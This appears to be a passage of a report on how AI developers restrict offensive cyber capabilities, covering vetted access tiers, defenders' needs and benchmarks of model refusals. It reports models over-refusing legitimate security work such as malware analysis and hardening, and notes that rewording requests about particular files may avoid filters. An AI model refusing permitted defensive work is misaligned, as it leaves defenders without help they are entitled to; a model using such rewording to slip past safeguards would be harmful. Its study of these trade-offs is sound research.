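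Anthropic came closest to partial removal when it left hacking tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, which then lagged far behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits. But the next version, Opus 5.5, matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic now relies on filters to keep the public from using that skill. When it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra production safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious requests least often. Once Anthropic lifts most of the filters for an approved user, the identity check and monitoring have to provide most of the protection.

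OpenAI has separate models, but the public one keeps its attack skills. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by further training its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks such as finding unknown flaws and chaining exploits together. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the new model did better than Sol on one exploit-writing test. Sol did better on a harder test, which required a full exploit for a flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The two models differ far more in which requests they carry out. On OpenAI's own set of advanced attack requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and Sol 1.5%. OpenAI is therefore blocking a skill that Sol has, so "partial removal" describes a proposal better than it describes either company's current practice.

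### Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the aim was to give them time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. In June the company added 150 more organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also had access.

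At that time Anthropic said that it had not built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber skills, and that it knew of no other developer that had. Meanwhile, a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, relaxed the filters on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models for approved security teams.

On 6 October Anthropic combined the two programmes into one with three tiers. All three include its strongest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but higher tiers have fewer blocks. The table gives the conditions Anthropic had set by early December.

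| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

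Specialized Access is for teams authorized to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government, and Glasswing members move into this tier. Anthropic says most infrastructure operators need only Defense Access. In every tier, the company still prohibits extortion, physical damage, mass destruction of data and attacks that overload a service.

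An in-house attack team that wants Red Team Access must prove that its employer runs a serious security programme, for instance with a recognised security certificate. Someone with authority over the systems must approve each test in advance. The organisation must also run background checks, control the devices its staff use, restrict their outgoing network traffic and use phishing-resistant logins.

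Members accept monitoring in return. Anthropic stores their data to look for misuse, and by default its staff can review activity that automated systems flag. This is a problem for companies whose policies or clients forbid suppliers to keep data. An organisation that already has an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can join for internal work without having its data stored. The others, which are most of these companies, have to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a planned option that would let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control.

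Antipov (2026), in *Anthropic открыла три уровня доступа к сильнейшим кибервозможностям Claude*, reports that Anthropic tested the access tiers by giving Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage attack scenarios. The public version blocked every scenario. With Defense Access, the filters stopped 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of 50. Defense Access does not cover staging a whole attack, so the 46 blocks were correct, but they show that this tier gives a penetration tester very little. The test does not show how often Defense Access wrongly blocks the work it is meant for, such as malware analysis. Anthropic tells approved users to expect some blocks on permitted work in every tier.

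### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme follows the same idea. In June 2026 it offered verified defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards, and reserved a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for work such as penetration testing. On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. At the time, many defenders were facing high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

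Daybreak Blue is for incident response, malware analysis, code review and checking patches. At launch it switched off the separate filters on GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's refusal training in place, so it raised Sol's completion rate on the advanced attack requests only from 1.5% to 2.0%. As with Anthropic's test, the low figure is weak evidence about everyday defensive work, since most of the attack requests fall under Daybreak Red.

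Vetted users can still be refused. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to approved users, yet the model completed just 57.3% of the same requests, and OpenAI says security researchers complained of persistent refusals. In one example, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused to write a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, which can include the files that keep a user logged in. GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the tool. OpenAI presents this as an improvement, and it is one for authorised testers. But an account thief would want the same tool, so the safety of the arrangement depends almost entirely on who is approved.

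Jared Atkinson, technology chief at the security company SpecterOps, reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete a job that earlier models had failed to complete in several weeks of on-and-off attempts. Atkinson was an early customer, and OpenAI chose to publish his testimonial. It does not show how much of the improvement came from fewer refusals and how much from a more skilful model.

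Daybreak Blue has also fallen behind OpenAI's releases. By late November, OpenAI had reduced refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra. Blue users must therefore choose between the newest model with the same restrictions as the public and an older one with fewer restrictions. Red users get reduced refusals on all of them, though GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals for Blue users on Astra.

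OpenAI reported thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations when it described its help for American water utilities. Anthropic's Glasswing had about 200 organisations after its June expansion. Neither company's programme rules include the number of applicants it has rejected, and Anthropic's also omit the total number of approved users.

### Small firms and independent researchers

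The Frontier Model Forum warned that smaller organisations may not meet strict vetting requirements, and Anthropic has made some allowance for them. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a single proof, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with no such proof can instead qualify by showing that it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs two certified testers and has done recent client work. Consultants who work alone and firms in their first year cannot qualify this second way, however skilled they are.

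Approval also covers only an organisation's own systems. A testing firm needs a second approval from Anthropic, which takes about a week, before it can use the model on clients' systems. The clients may receive finished work but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. OpenAI likewise limits Daybreak to internal work and refers companies that serve customers to a partner programme.

Independent researchers can join only the lower tier at either company. OpenAI announced in August that both Daybreak tiers were open to approved individuals, but by November individuals could no longer apply for Red, the higher tier. A few had access as exceptions. Even Blue, the lower tier, requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key.

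Vetting is also harder for newcomers, because applicants show that they are defenders partly through past defensive work. Anthropic initially announced Defense Access for researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The rules in force in December do not mention such a record, but applicants still have to describe their security work. Saxe wants graduate students to experiment with these models, but they may have little security work to describe.

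### Teams outside the United States

Anthropic does not reserve either of its lower tiers for Americans, and it says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible for Specialized Access at home and abroad. But several of its criteria work against some foreign applicants. Anthropic considers the laws an organisation operates under and the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities elsewhere or that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

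These are reasonable concerns about misuse, but an honest defender can't remove them by submitting a better application. A hospital's security team in a country whose government can compel access needs to protect its patients as much as one in Ohio does. The June export controls showed that access can also end for political reasons, since the order covered every foreign national regardless of what Anthropic knew about them.

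### Results without direct access

Both companies offer indirect access to defenders who cannot qualify for direct access or would not know what to do with an exploit. Anthropic argues that direct access is the most dangerous kind because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack, while someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has far less control. It therefore lets Mythos 5 scan its enterprise customers' code and propose fixes that a person must approve, and it works with security vendors who run the model inside their own products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with the company's security partners.

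Fuller access for vetted defenders suits a regional hospital with two IT workers, and it also reaches volunteers. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects free regular scans from its strongest models. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and water utilities up to $1 million in credits.

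This arrangement is less useful to incident responders and vulnerability researchers. A scanner that returns patches can't help someone who has found an unfamiliar program on a server and needs to ask a series of questions the vendor did not foresee. The arrangement also doesn't reduce the need for a model with attack skills, because a product that checks whether a flaw is exploitable depends on one.

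### Mistakes and withdrawals

In July 2026 Anthropic said it expected to wrongly reject some eligible applicants and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and those who qualify only for a lower tier than they requested get that tier in the meantime.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw approved access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation can also lose access without doing anything wrong. If it uses Anthropic's developer console and exceeds the user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The power to withdraw access helps make fuller access defensible, because it lets the developer stop a criminal who passed the checks or stole an approved account. But it also gives legitimate teams a reason to keep another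 model ready.

These mistakes would matter more if the public model lacked the skill, because a wrongly rejected defender could no longer get an occasional answer by rephrasing a request.

### Whether vetting restores what was lost

The loss formula from the first section can show when vetting is worth the trouble. In its invented example, a restriction cost an incident responder 5 points of value. Let V be the effort of applying and p the chance of approval, and suppose that approval restores the full model. The responder's expected loss is then:

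Expected loss = V + (1 − p) × 5

A large company might find the application easy (V = 1) and approval likely (p = 0.9), so applying would cut its expected loss from 5 to 1.5. For a small firm that would have to buy new devices and arrange background checks, V might be 3 and p only 0.5. Applying would raise its expected loss from 5 to 5.5. Applying is worthwhile only when p × 5 exceeds V, so a count of rejected applicants would miss the firms that had good reason not to apply.

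The formula assumes that an approved user gets everything back. If approved users still lose 1 point to wrong refusals, the large company's expected loss rises to 2.4. The wait for approval also matters. Attackers were trying to exploit React2Shell within hours of its announcement, so even a two-day review is too slow for a team that applies after an intruder has arrived.

To estimate these quantities for real defenders, the developers would have to publish approval rates and waiting times by organisation size and country, and someone would have to survey qualified security workers who never applied. The effect of the remaining blocks is easier to measure. A developer could give the same defensive tasks, such as decoding malware or confirming a reported flaw, to the public version, each vetted tier and a version with no cyber filters, then compare how many tasks each completes and how long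 it takes. The published tests used attack requests, so they show that the tiers differ but not whether a malware analyst with Defense Access or Daybreak Blue can do a normal day's work.

The same developers would need to report how many approved accounts they later closed for abuse. A programme that quickly admitted nearly every defender would restore most of what defenders lost, but if it also admitted many criminals, it would return the skill to the people the restriction was meant to keep it from.

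## How defenders use offensive knowledge

Penetration testers, incident responders and vulnerability researchers all need to understand attacks, but only testers regularly have to carry them out. Responders study attacks by other people, and researchers can often stop at a proof of concept. What each group would lose if a model lacked exploit skills depends on which steps of their job require those skills.

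The table separates understanding how attacks work from being able to carry them out, which includes writing exploits. A skill is rated indispensable if nobody could do the step properly without it. The ratings are judgements about the work, whether a person or a model does it.

| Job | Step | Understanding attacks | Carrying out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester | Agree the scope | Helpful | Unnecessary |
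| | Map the systems | Helpful | Unnecessary |
| | Exploit weaknesses | Indispensable | Indispensable |
| | Move through the network | Indispensable | Indispensable |
| | Report to the client | Helpful | Unnecessary |
| Incident responder | Read the logs | Helpful | Unnecessary |
| | Take malware apart | Indispensable | Unnecessary |
| | Reconstruct commands | Indispensable | Unnecessary |
| | Check that the intruder is gone | Indispensable | Helpful |
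| Vulnerability researcher | Find a flaw | Indispensable | Unnecessary |
| | Reproduce it | Indispensable | Helpful |
| | Judge its severity | Indispensable | Indispensable in hard cases |
| | Report it | Helpful | Unnecessary |
| | Test the patch | Indispensable | Helpful |

If a developer could withhold only the skills in the last column, by removal or by blocking, testers would lose most and responders least.

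### The penetration tester

A test begins with a contract that sets which systems are in scope, when the work may happen and what is off limits. The tester then maps the target by listing its machines, the services they offer and the software they run. Scanning tools already do much of this. According to SecurityBrief, van der Baan of the security consultancy NCC Group says AI tools increasingly help with early scanning and with matching exposed software to known weaknesses.

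Attack skill becomes essential at the third step. A scanner only lists possible weaknesses, so the tester tries to exploit them to find out which ones an intruder could use. After breaking into one machine, the tester moves through the network, looking for saved passwords, accounts with too many permissions and machines that trust each other. The aim is to learn whether an intruder could reach something valuable, such as the payroll database.

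Testers and intruders often get into systems and move through them without exploiting a software flaw. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A model that couldn't write an exploit might still do a good part of this work for both testers and intruders.

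Writing the final report requires different knowledge. An article in teiss points out that the damage an exploit could do depends on what the affected system connects to, and a model lacks that information unless someone supplies it. The report also needs to explain to the developer what to change and why.

*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) argues that a shortage of people with attack skills severely limits how much testing organisations can do, and cites a 19.1% increase in that shortage in 2025. AI models could help to fill the gap. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at certain kinds of penetration testing on live company networks. But a model can do a tester's work only if it can attack, so removing offensive knowledge would do the most harm to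 organisations that can't hire testers.

### The incident responder

An incident responder starts by reading the logs for traces of the intruder, to work out which account or machine behaved oddly first. Much of this is searching and sorting, but a responder who knows how intrusions usually unfold will find the important lines sooner.

The responder then takes apart any malware to learn what it changes and which outside servers it contacts. Intruders often disguise their programs and commands to get them past security software, so the responder has to undo the disguise and work out what each command did. The responder needs a thorough understanding of attacks to do this, but doesn't have to write attack code.

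The last step is to check that the intruder has gone. In the React2Shell case that Japan's response centre reconstructed, a responder who stopped at the first intruder's program would have missed the back doors that other intruders added. Knowing where intruders usually hide a way back in, such as an extra account or a program that restarts on a schedule, helps with this check. Being able to carry out an attack helps only with testing the repair, which involves repeating the original attack on a copy of the server.

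Responders learn much of what they know from people who publish attack techniques. IBM gives the example of Kerberoasting, a way to obtain the passwords of service accounts on Windows networks. One person described the technique, another built a tool for it, and a third worked out how to detect it. If a developer filtered every text about attacks out of the training data, it would also remove much of the material a model needs to learn to recognise attacks. Crude removal could therefore hurt responders even though they never write exploits. Blocking hurts them when a filter misclassifies their malware samples as an attacker's work, or when a model refuses to help, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

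### The vulnerability researcher

Finding an unknown flaw requires a sense of how programs fail, and AI has made the search much faster. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that British government departments found more than 400 vulnerabilities in their own systems by testing frontier models at hackathons. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code on a machine remotely.

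The researcher must then reproduce the flaw, because many suspected flaws turn out not to be dangerous. Chris Anley, NCC Group's chief scientist, told TechCrunch in July 2026 that it is hard to confirm that a bug is dangerous without trying to exploit it. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), which summarises his remarks, explains that an attacker may be unable to reach the faulty code in practice. The flaw may also depend on a rare configuration, or may not allow the action the developers fear.

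Suppose a function in a program breaks when it receives a very long name, but another part of the program rejects long names before they reach it. No outsider can trigger the flaw, though someone who reads only that function might call it critical. Trying to reproduce the flaw through the program's normal inputs would expose the check, which is easy to miss when reading the code.

NCC Group says it sees huge volumes of AI-generated findings that are first rated 9 or more out of 10 for severity and later downgraded. Sometimes nobody can reach or exploit the flaw, sometimes a separate control already contains it, and sometimes the model hallucinated it. The company sells the service of checking such findings, but others have met the same problem. PentesterLab (2026) describes a bug-hunting bot whose raw findings were about 80% false. Its makers added a second agent to try to disprove the findings,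 but that share fell only to about 60%.

Stephen Sims, who teaches exploit writing at the SANS Institute, proposes a stricter standard in *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*. He wants testers to treat a model's output as a lead until they can say what the attacker controls, which security boundary the attack crosses and what harm they have demonstrated. They should also be able to give the exact steps to reproduce the attack and explain how to confirm a fix.

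A model can do some of this checking too. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes asking an agent to produce a specific, measurable effect that only a real flaw would allow, then replaying its evidence independently. A strict check lets through fewer false alarms but may reject real flaws. The agent must also be able to produce the effect, so a model without attack skills could report suspected flaws but would struggle to prove them.

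It is harder to judge a flaw's severity than to establish that it exists. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports research by the security firm VulnCheck, which found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws by July 2026. The other 99% could still be dangerous, since attackers may not have got round to them or may have found easier routes. But a maintainer with hundreds of reports needs to pick out the few that matter, and a working exploit is the most convincing evidence that a flaw is serious.

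A vulnerability report doesn't make users safer until the fix reaches them. SRLabs lists the remaining steps for open-source software: the maintainers accept the report, merge a fix and ship a release, and then the projects and companies that depend on the software adopt it. A good proof of concept helps maintainers accept the report and test the fix, but the rest is ordinary software work.

### A flaw in PHP

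CVE-2016-5399 was a flaw in a PHP function that reads bzip2-compressed files. PHP's developers first patched it in July 2016. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) use it in *CyberDualEval* to distinguish analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit, and the example shows what a defender can learn from each kind of evidence.

According to the analysis, PHP could keep reading a damaged file after decompression failed and write data outside the memory meant for it. Huzaifa Sidhpurwala of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, worked out the consequences in a public log, *CVE-2016-5399 php* (2016). The applications at risk were those that unpacked archives uploaded by strangers. Their owners could protect them by checking for an error after every read and stopping if there was one. Defenders could understand and apply this advice without an exploit.

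The analysis did not settle who should repair the flaw. PHP's developers blamed the bzip2 library, according to Debian's *CVE-2016-5399*, while Sidhpurwala pointed out that the library's manual told programmers to check for errors.

A proof of concept could crash PHP while a memory-checking tool was running. From the crash, a maintainer could confirm that the bug was real and that a crafted file could reach it, then test the patched version with the same file. But Debian lists the first fixes, in PHP 5.5.38, 5.6.24 and 7.0.9, as partial. An incomplete patch can stop one test file and still let a variant through, so testers have to consider what an attacker would try next.

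A public exploit demonstrated that the flaw could give an outsider a remote shell, which lets them type commands on the server. The crash had left open whether an attacker could run code, and Red Hat had logged only that this might be possible "under certain circumstances". The answer matters for the flaw's severity, on which the experts disagreed. Red Hat's *CVE-2016-5399* gives a score of 8.1 for a difficult attack over the network, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gives 7.8 for an easy attack that starts locally and needs a user's help.

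The exploit made little difference to most site owners, because the advice was to update either way. It was more useful to someone deciding how urgently to act. Red Hat rated its updates as moderate and released the first on 3 November 2016, more than three months after logging the flaw.

### How much a proof of concept gives away

If defenders could always make do with a harmless proof of concept, developers could withhold exploit skills at little cost to them. Saebo and colleagues tested how far apart the two are. Three security experts graded the minimal proof of concept for each of 430 flaws on a four-level scale:

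1. It shows only that an attacker can reach the flaw.
2. It gives the attacker a limited effect.
3. It gives the attacker a strong, reusable capability.
4. It already achieves the attack, or needs only trivial changes to do so.

The researchers then asked two open-weight models to write exploits for 76 flaws, with and without a working proof of concept. At level 4, the proof of concept raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. At level 3, DeepSeek rose from 14 to 17 out of 24 and MiMo from 11 to 18. Neither model produced an exploit for nine flaws at level 1, even with the proof of concept.

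The gains at the upper levels are unsurprising, since a level-4 proof is already nearly an exploit. The failures at level 1 are weaker evidence because the researchers had no working exploit for those nine flaws, so some may have been impossible to exploit.

Of the 430 minimal proofs, 273 fell in the upper two levels. To reproduce one of these flaws, a defender needs a proof that would also give an attacker much of a working exploit. React2Shell was probably one of them, because the flaw itself let an outsider run commands. The collection probably isn't typical, because many of its flaws come from databases of known exploits. If it were, a model limited to the lower two levels could reproduce only about a third of flaws.

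The boundary is also hard to draw. When two of the experts graded the same proof, they agreed only 82% of the time on whether it fell above or below the line between levels 2 and 3. A filter would have to make that judgement from a request, before the proof exists.

### What practitioners ask AI to do

The largest surveys come from companies that connect businesses with freelance vulnerability researchers. Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026) reports that 82% of the more than 2,000 platform users it covers use AI in their work, up from 64% in 2023. They use it to write scripts, gather information about targets, read messy code, sort scan results and polish reports. Some also use it to generate payloads, the inputs that carry out an attack. HackerOne, a rival, reports that 70% of researchers use AI tools, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’*. Both companies promote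 AI on their platforms, so they have an interest in high figures.

Practitioners use these tools more than they trust them. *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey in which over three quarters of professionals said their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws.

A field study of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intruders, covered 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation put to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% of the queries concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% concerned writing or editing text, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) notes that the analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data and made the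 decisions themselves. The same paper describes a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong.

None of this shows heavy use of AI for exploits, but that may be because GPT-4 was far weaker at attacks than the models of late 2026, and people tend to ask a model for what it does well. Some researchers also keep exploit work away from hosted models to protect valuable secrets. Paolo Stagno, technology chief at the exploit-buying company Crowdfense, said that colleagues use the leading cloud models mainly to work out how finished programs function, and that they look for flaws and write exploits with models on the company's own machines. Researchers like these would lose little if a hosted model could no longer write exploits.

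### Work that needs little attack knowledge

Much of defence is installing patches, limiting account permissions, keeping backups and sorting routine alerts. Mike Maddison, NCC Group's chief executive, calls the basics the most important defence. He writes that many major breaches of recent years came from deceiving people rather than from unknown flaws.

Advances in AI attacks have not changed that advice. On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to news that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, both of which an IT worker can do without writing an exploit.

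Patching has limits, though. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites an estimate by the security firm Mandiant that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a patch exists. Access controls and backups can limit the damage in the meantime, but someone still has to notice the intruder. NCC Group says that repairing flaws probably costs several times more than finding them, partly because people must approve changes to running systems. Defenders save some of that effort by using attack knowledge to decide which repairs can wait.

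Counting security jobs would not show how much of defence is this basic work, because the same person may both install patches and examine malware. The GPT-4 field study gives a rough minimum for one kind of team, since 22% of the queries were about writing and editing text, which required almost no attack knowledge. The command queries probably included plenty of routine administration too. The share should be higher among general IT staff, who spend less time on intruders. Basic work may well make up most of all defensive work, but that is a guess.

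### How to measure the dependence

The most direct evidence would come from a trial with two versions of a model that differ only in their ability to exploit flaws. Testers, responders and researchers would work through past cases with known answers, some with one version, some with the other and some with no model. Both versions would run without cyber filters, so refusals would not distort the comparison. Another group would use the full model with its normal filters, to separate the effect of blocking requests from the effect of removing knowledge.

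The trial would need to record accuracy and time for each step. If responders did equally well with both versions of the model but testers did much worse with the weaker one, removal would do little harm to incident response, and vetted access could go mainly to testers. If researchers using the weaker version passed on more false alarms or approved more faulty patches, removal would also harm everyone who relies on their reports.

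Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 come close to such a pair, since they differ far more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. They may also differ in other ways that affect defensive work, so a developer would get a clearer result by training two versions for the purpose.

A cheaper study would ask working defenders to record, for a few weeks, every task in which they needed a proof of concept or an exploit. Experts could then grade each task on the four-level scale. If most everyday tasks fell in the lower two levels, a model could help with them while giving attackers little. If most fell in the upper two, defenders would need much the same help as attackers, and restricting it would keep defenders from doing a large part of their work.

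## What defenders lost when models refused

Three sources show models refusing legitimate security work: a November 2026 test of ten models, a collection of requests from a student competition, and Hugging Face's account of an intrusion in July 2026. Because all three concern blocked requests, they do not show what defenders would lose if a developer removed a model's offensive cyber skills instead.

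### How often current models refuse

Saebo and colleagues turned each of the 430 flaws in their benchmark, CyberDualEval, into three separate tasks, for a total of 1,290. In the first, an AI agent receives a program's source code and must find and explain a vulnerability in it. In the second, it also receives a description of the flaw and must write a minimal proof of concept. In the third, it receives the same material as in the second but must write a full exploit. Each task starts afresh, so an agent that refuses to write an exploit can still get credit for the analysis.

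A refusal counts as a mistake only if the request was safe, so the researchers had to decide which requests were safe. They treat all the analysis tasks as safe and all the exploits as risky. Among the proofs of concept, they count the 157 at levels 1 and 2 of their four-level scale as safe and the 273 at levels 3 and 4 as risky. By this standard, a model that made no mistakes would accept 587 requests and refuse 703.

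The researchers tested seven hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI and three open-weight models from Chinese developers. Five of the hosted models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. They refused all the risky requests, but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Among the open-weight models, MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten of the 1,290 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five, and GLM 5.3 refused none.

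Part of the hosted models' error rate comes from a deliberate policy of reserving proofs of concept for vetted users. Low-risk proofs of concept make up 27% of the safe requests, so any developer with this policy will refuse at least that share. This explains almost all of GPT-6 Astra's 28% error rate, since it refused only five of the 430 analysis tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest error rate, refused nearly half of the analysis tasks. Defenders could therefore use Astra to look for flaws but not to confirm them, and often could not use Opus 5.5 for either.

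Anthropic says it lets the public look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, so many of the Opus 5.5 refusals look like errors. The refusals seem to have depended on how the researchers set the task. For 190 of the analysis tasks, the researchers named the files to search and asked for an answer in a fixed format that a program could check. Opus 5.5 solved about 147 of these, or 78% of those it accepted, so it must have accepted about 188. It accepted only about 33 of the other 240, which were more open-ended. Three quarters of those 240 also came from a collection that nearly always supplies a running copy of the vulnerable program, which the agent could probe. Either difference could have triggered the filter. If the wording was responsible, defenders could avoid many refusals by asking about particular files.

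The other two hosted models let more requests through but were bad at telling low-risk requests from high-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the low-risk proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the high-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused just 3.8% of the low-risk ones and 12.8% of the high-risk ones. On the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check, Opus 4.8 succeeded 21.6% of the time and Terra 41.4%, so their looser filters would have helped attackers too.

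Of the hosted models' 5,614 refusals, 5,586 (99.5%) came not from the models themselves but from a provider's filter that stopped the request or passed it to a weaker model. A provider can loosen such a filter without retraining the model. The figures may overstate what some users would lose. If Anthropic's system passed a request from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, the researchers recorded a refusal and ended the run, although a real user might have got a useful answer from Opus 5.

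Some refusals also came late. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (word fragments) before a filter stopped it, and GPT-5.6 Terra processed about 367,000. A defender would have paid for that work and waited for it, though in 12 cases the agent had already left behind a working proof of concept or exploit. Newer filters act sooner. GPT-6.1 Terra averaged about 1,500 tokens, and GPT-6 Astra stopped at once in 863 of its 865 refusals.

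### Whether another model could do the work

On the safe tasks with checkable results, the three open-weight models succeeded between 62% and 68% of the time. Opus 5.5 came close to the lowest of them, even though it refused every proof of concept, because it did so well on the analysis tasks it accepted. On these tasks, defenders had little reason to leave Opus 5.5 if they only wanted to find flaws, but good reason to switch to an open-weight model if they needed proofs of concept.

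These results give a rough idea of two terms in the loss formula, R (the value of the restricted model) and A (the value of the alternative). They don't measure C, the cost of switching, which critics of restrictions expect to hurt defenders most. They also don't measure F, because every hosted model ran with its filters on and no tester had vetted access. Attackers can use the same alternatives, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 can build complete exploits by itself.

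The benchmark also covers only part of defence. Its tasks resemble a vulnerability researcher's work and don't include analysing malware, reading logs or testing patches. Each model attempted each task once, at the provider's default reasoning length. Filters also change quickly, and the benchmark did not include Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2, which blocks fewer requests, as Pogorelec reported.

### Requests from student defenders

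*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined work closer to an incident responder's. It analysed 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The paper appeared in March 2026 but tested models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3), so its refusal rates are out of date. It is now mainly useful for showing which kinds of request led to refusals.

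The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%, although every one came from a legitimate defender. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. Malware analysis followed at 34.3%, vulnerability assessment at 22.7% and incident response at 18.9%. The models refused no requests for log analysis.

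Campbell and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it declined outright, told the student to consult a professional or offered only generic advice, so some students whose requests were counted as refused still got a little help. The main text does not give the number of requests for each kind of task, and the highest refusal rates may be based on few requests. The refusal rate for hardening is surprising because that work seldom requires attack skills.

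The models were more likely to refuse requests containing attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", refusing 30.5% of them and 11.2% of the rest. But these rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such words and that those requests account for about 37 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had another cause.

The researchers trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the request's whole meaning scored 0.827. The researchers conclude that refusals depended on how closely a request resembled harmful material overall. If so, defenders could not avoid refusals just by changing a few words, because their work resembles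 an attacker's.

Campbell and colleagues also planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score in the competition, which would have come closer to measuring harm. They report no result in the main text. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because a team under heavier attack would probably ask more questions that models refuse and would also lose more points.

### Telling the model who is asking

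When students said that they were defenders or had permission for the work, the models refused 21.8% of their requests, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. These students may have been asking riskier questions, so the researchers tried the same tasks again without the statements. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the statements seem to have caused most of the difference. When a request contained both a claim of authorisation and an attack word, the models refused half the time.

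One explanation is that attackers often make the same claims in jailbreaks, so the models had learned to treat them as signs of misuse. Some caution is sensible, since anyone can claim to work in security.

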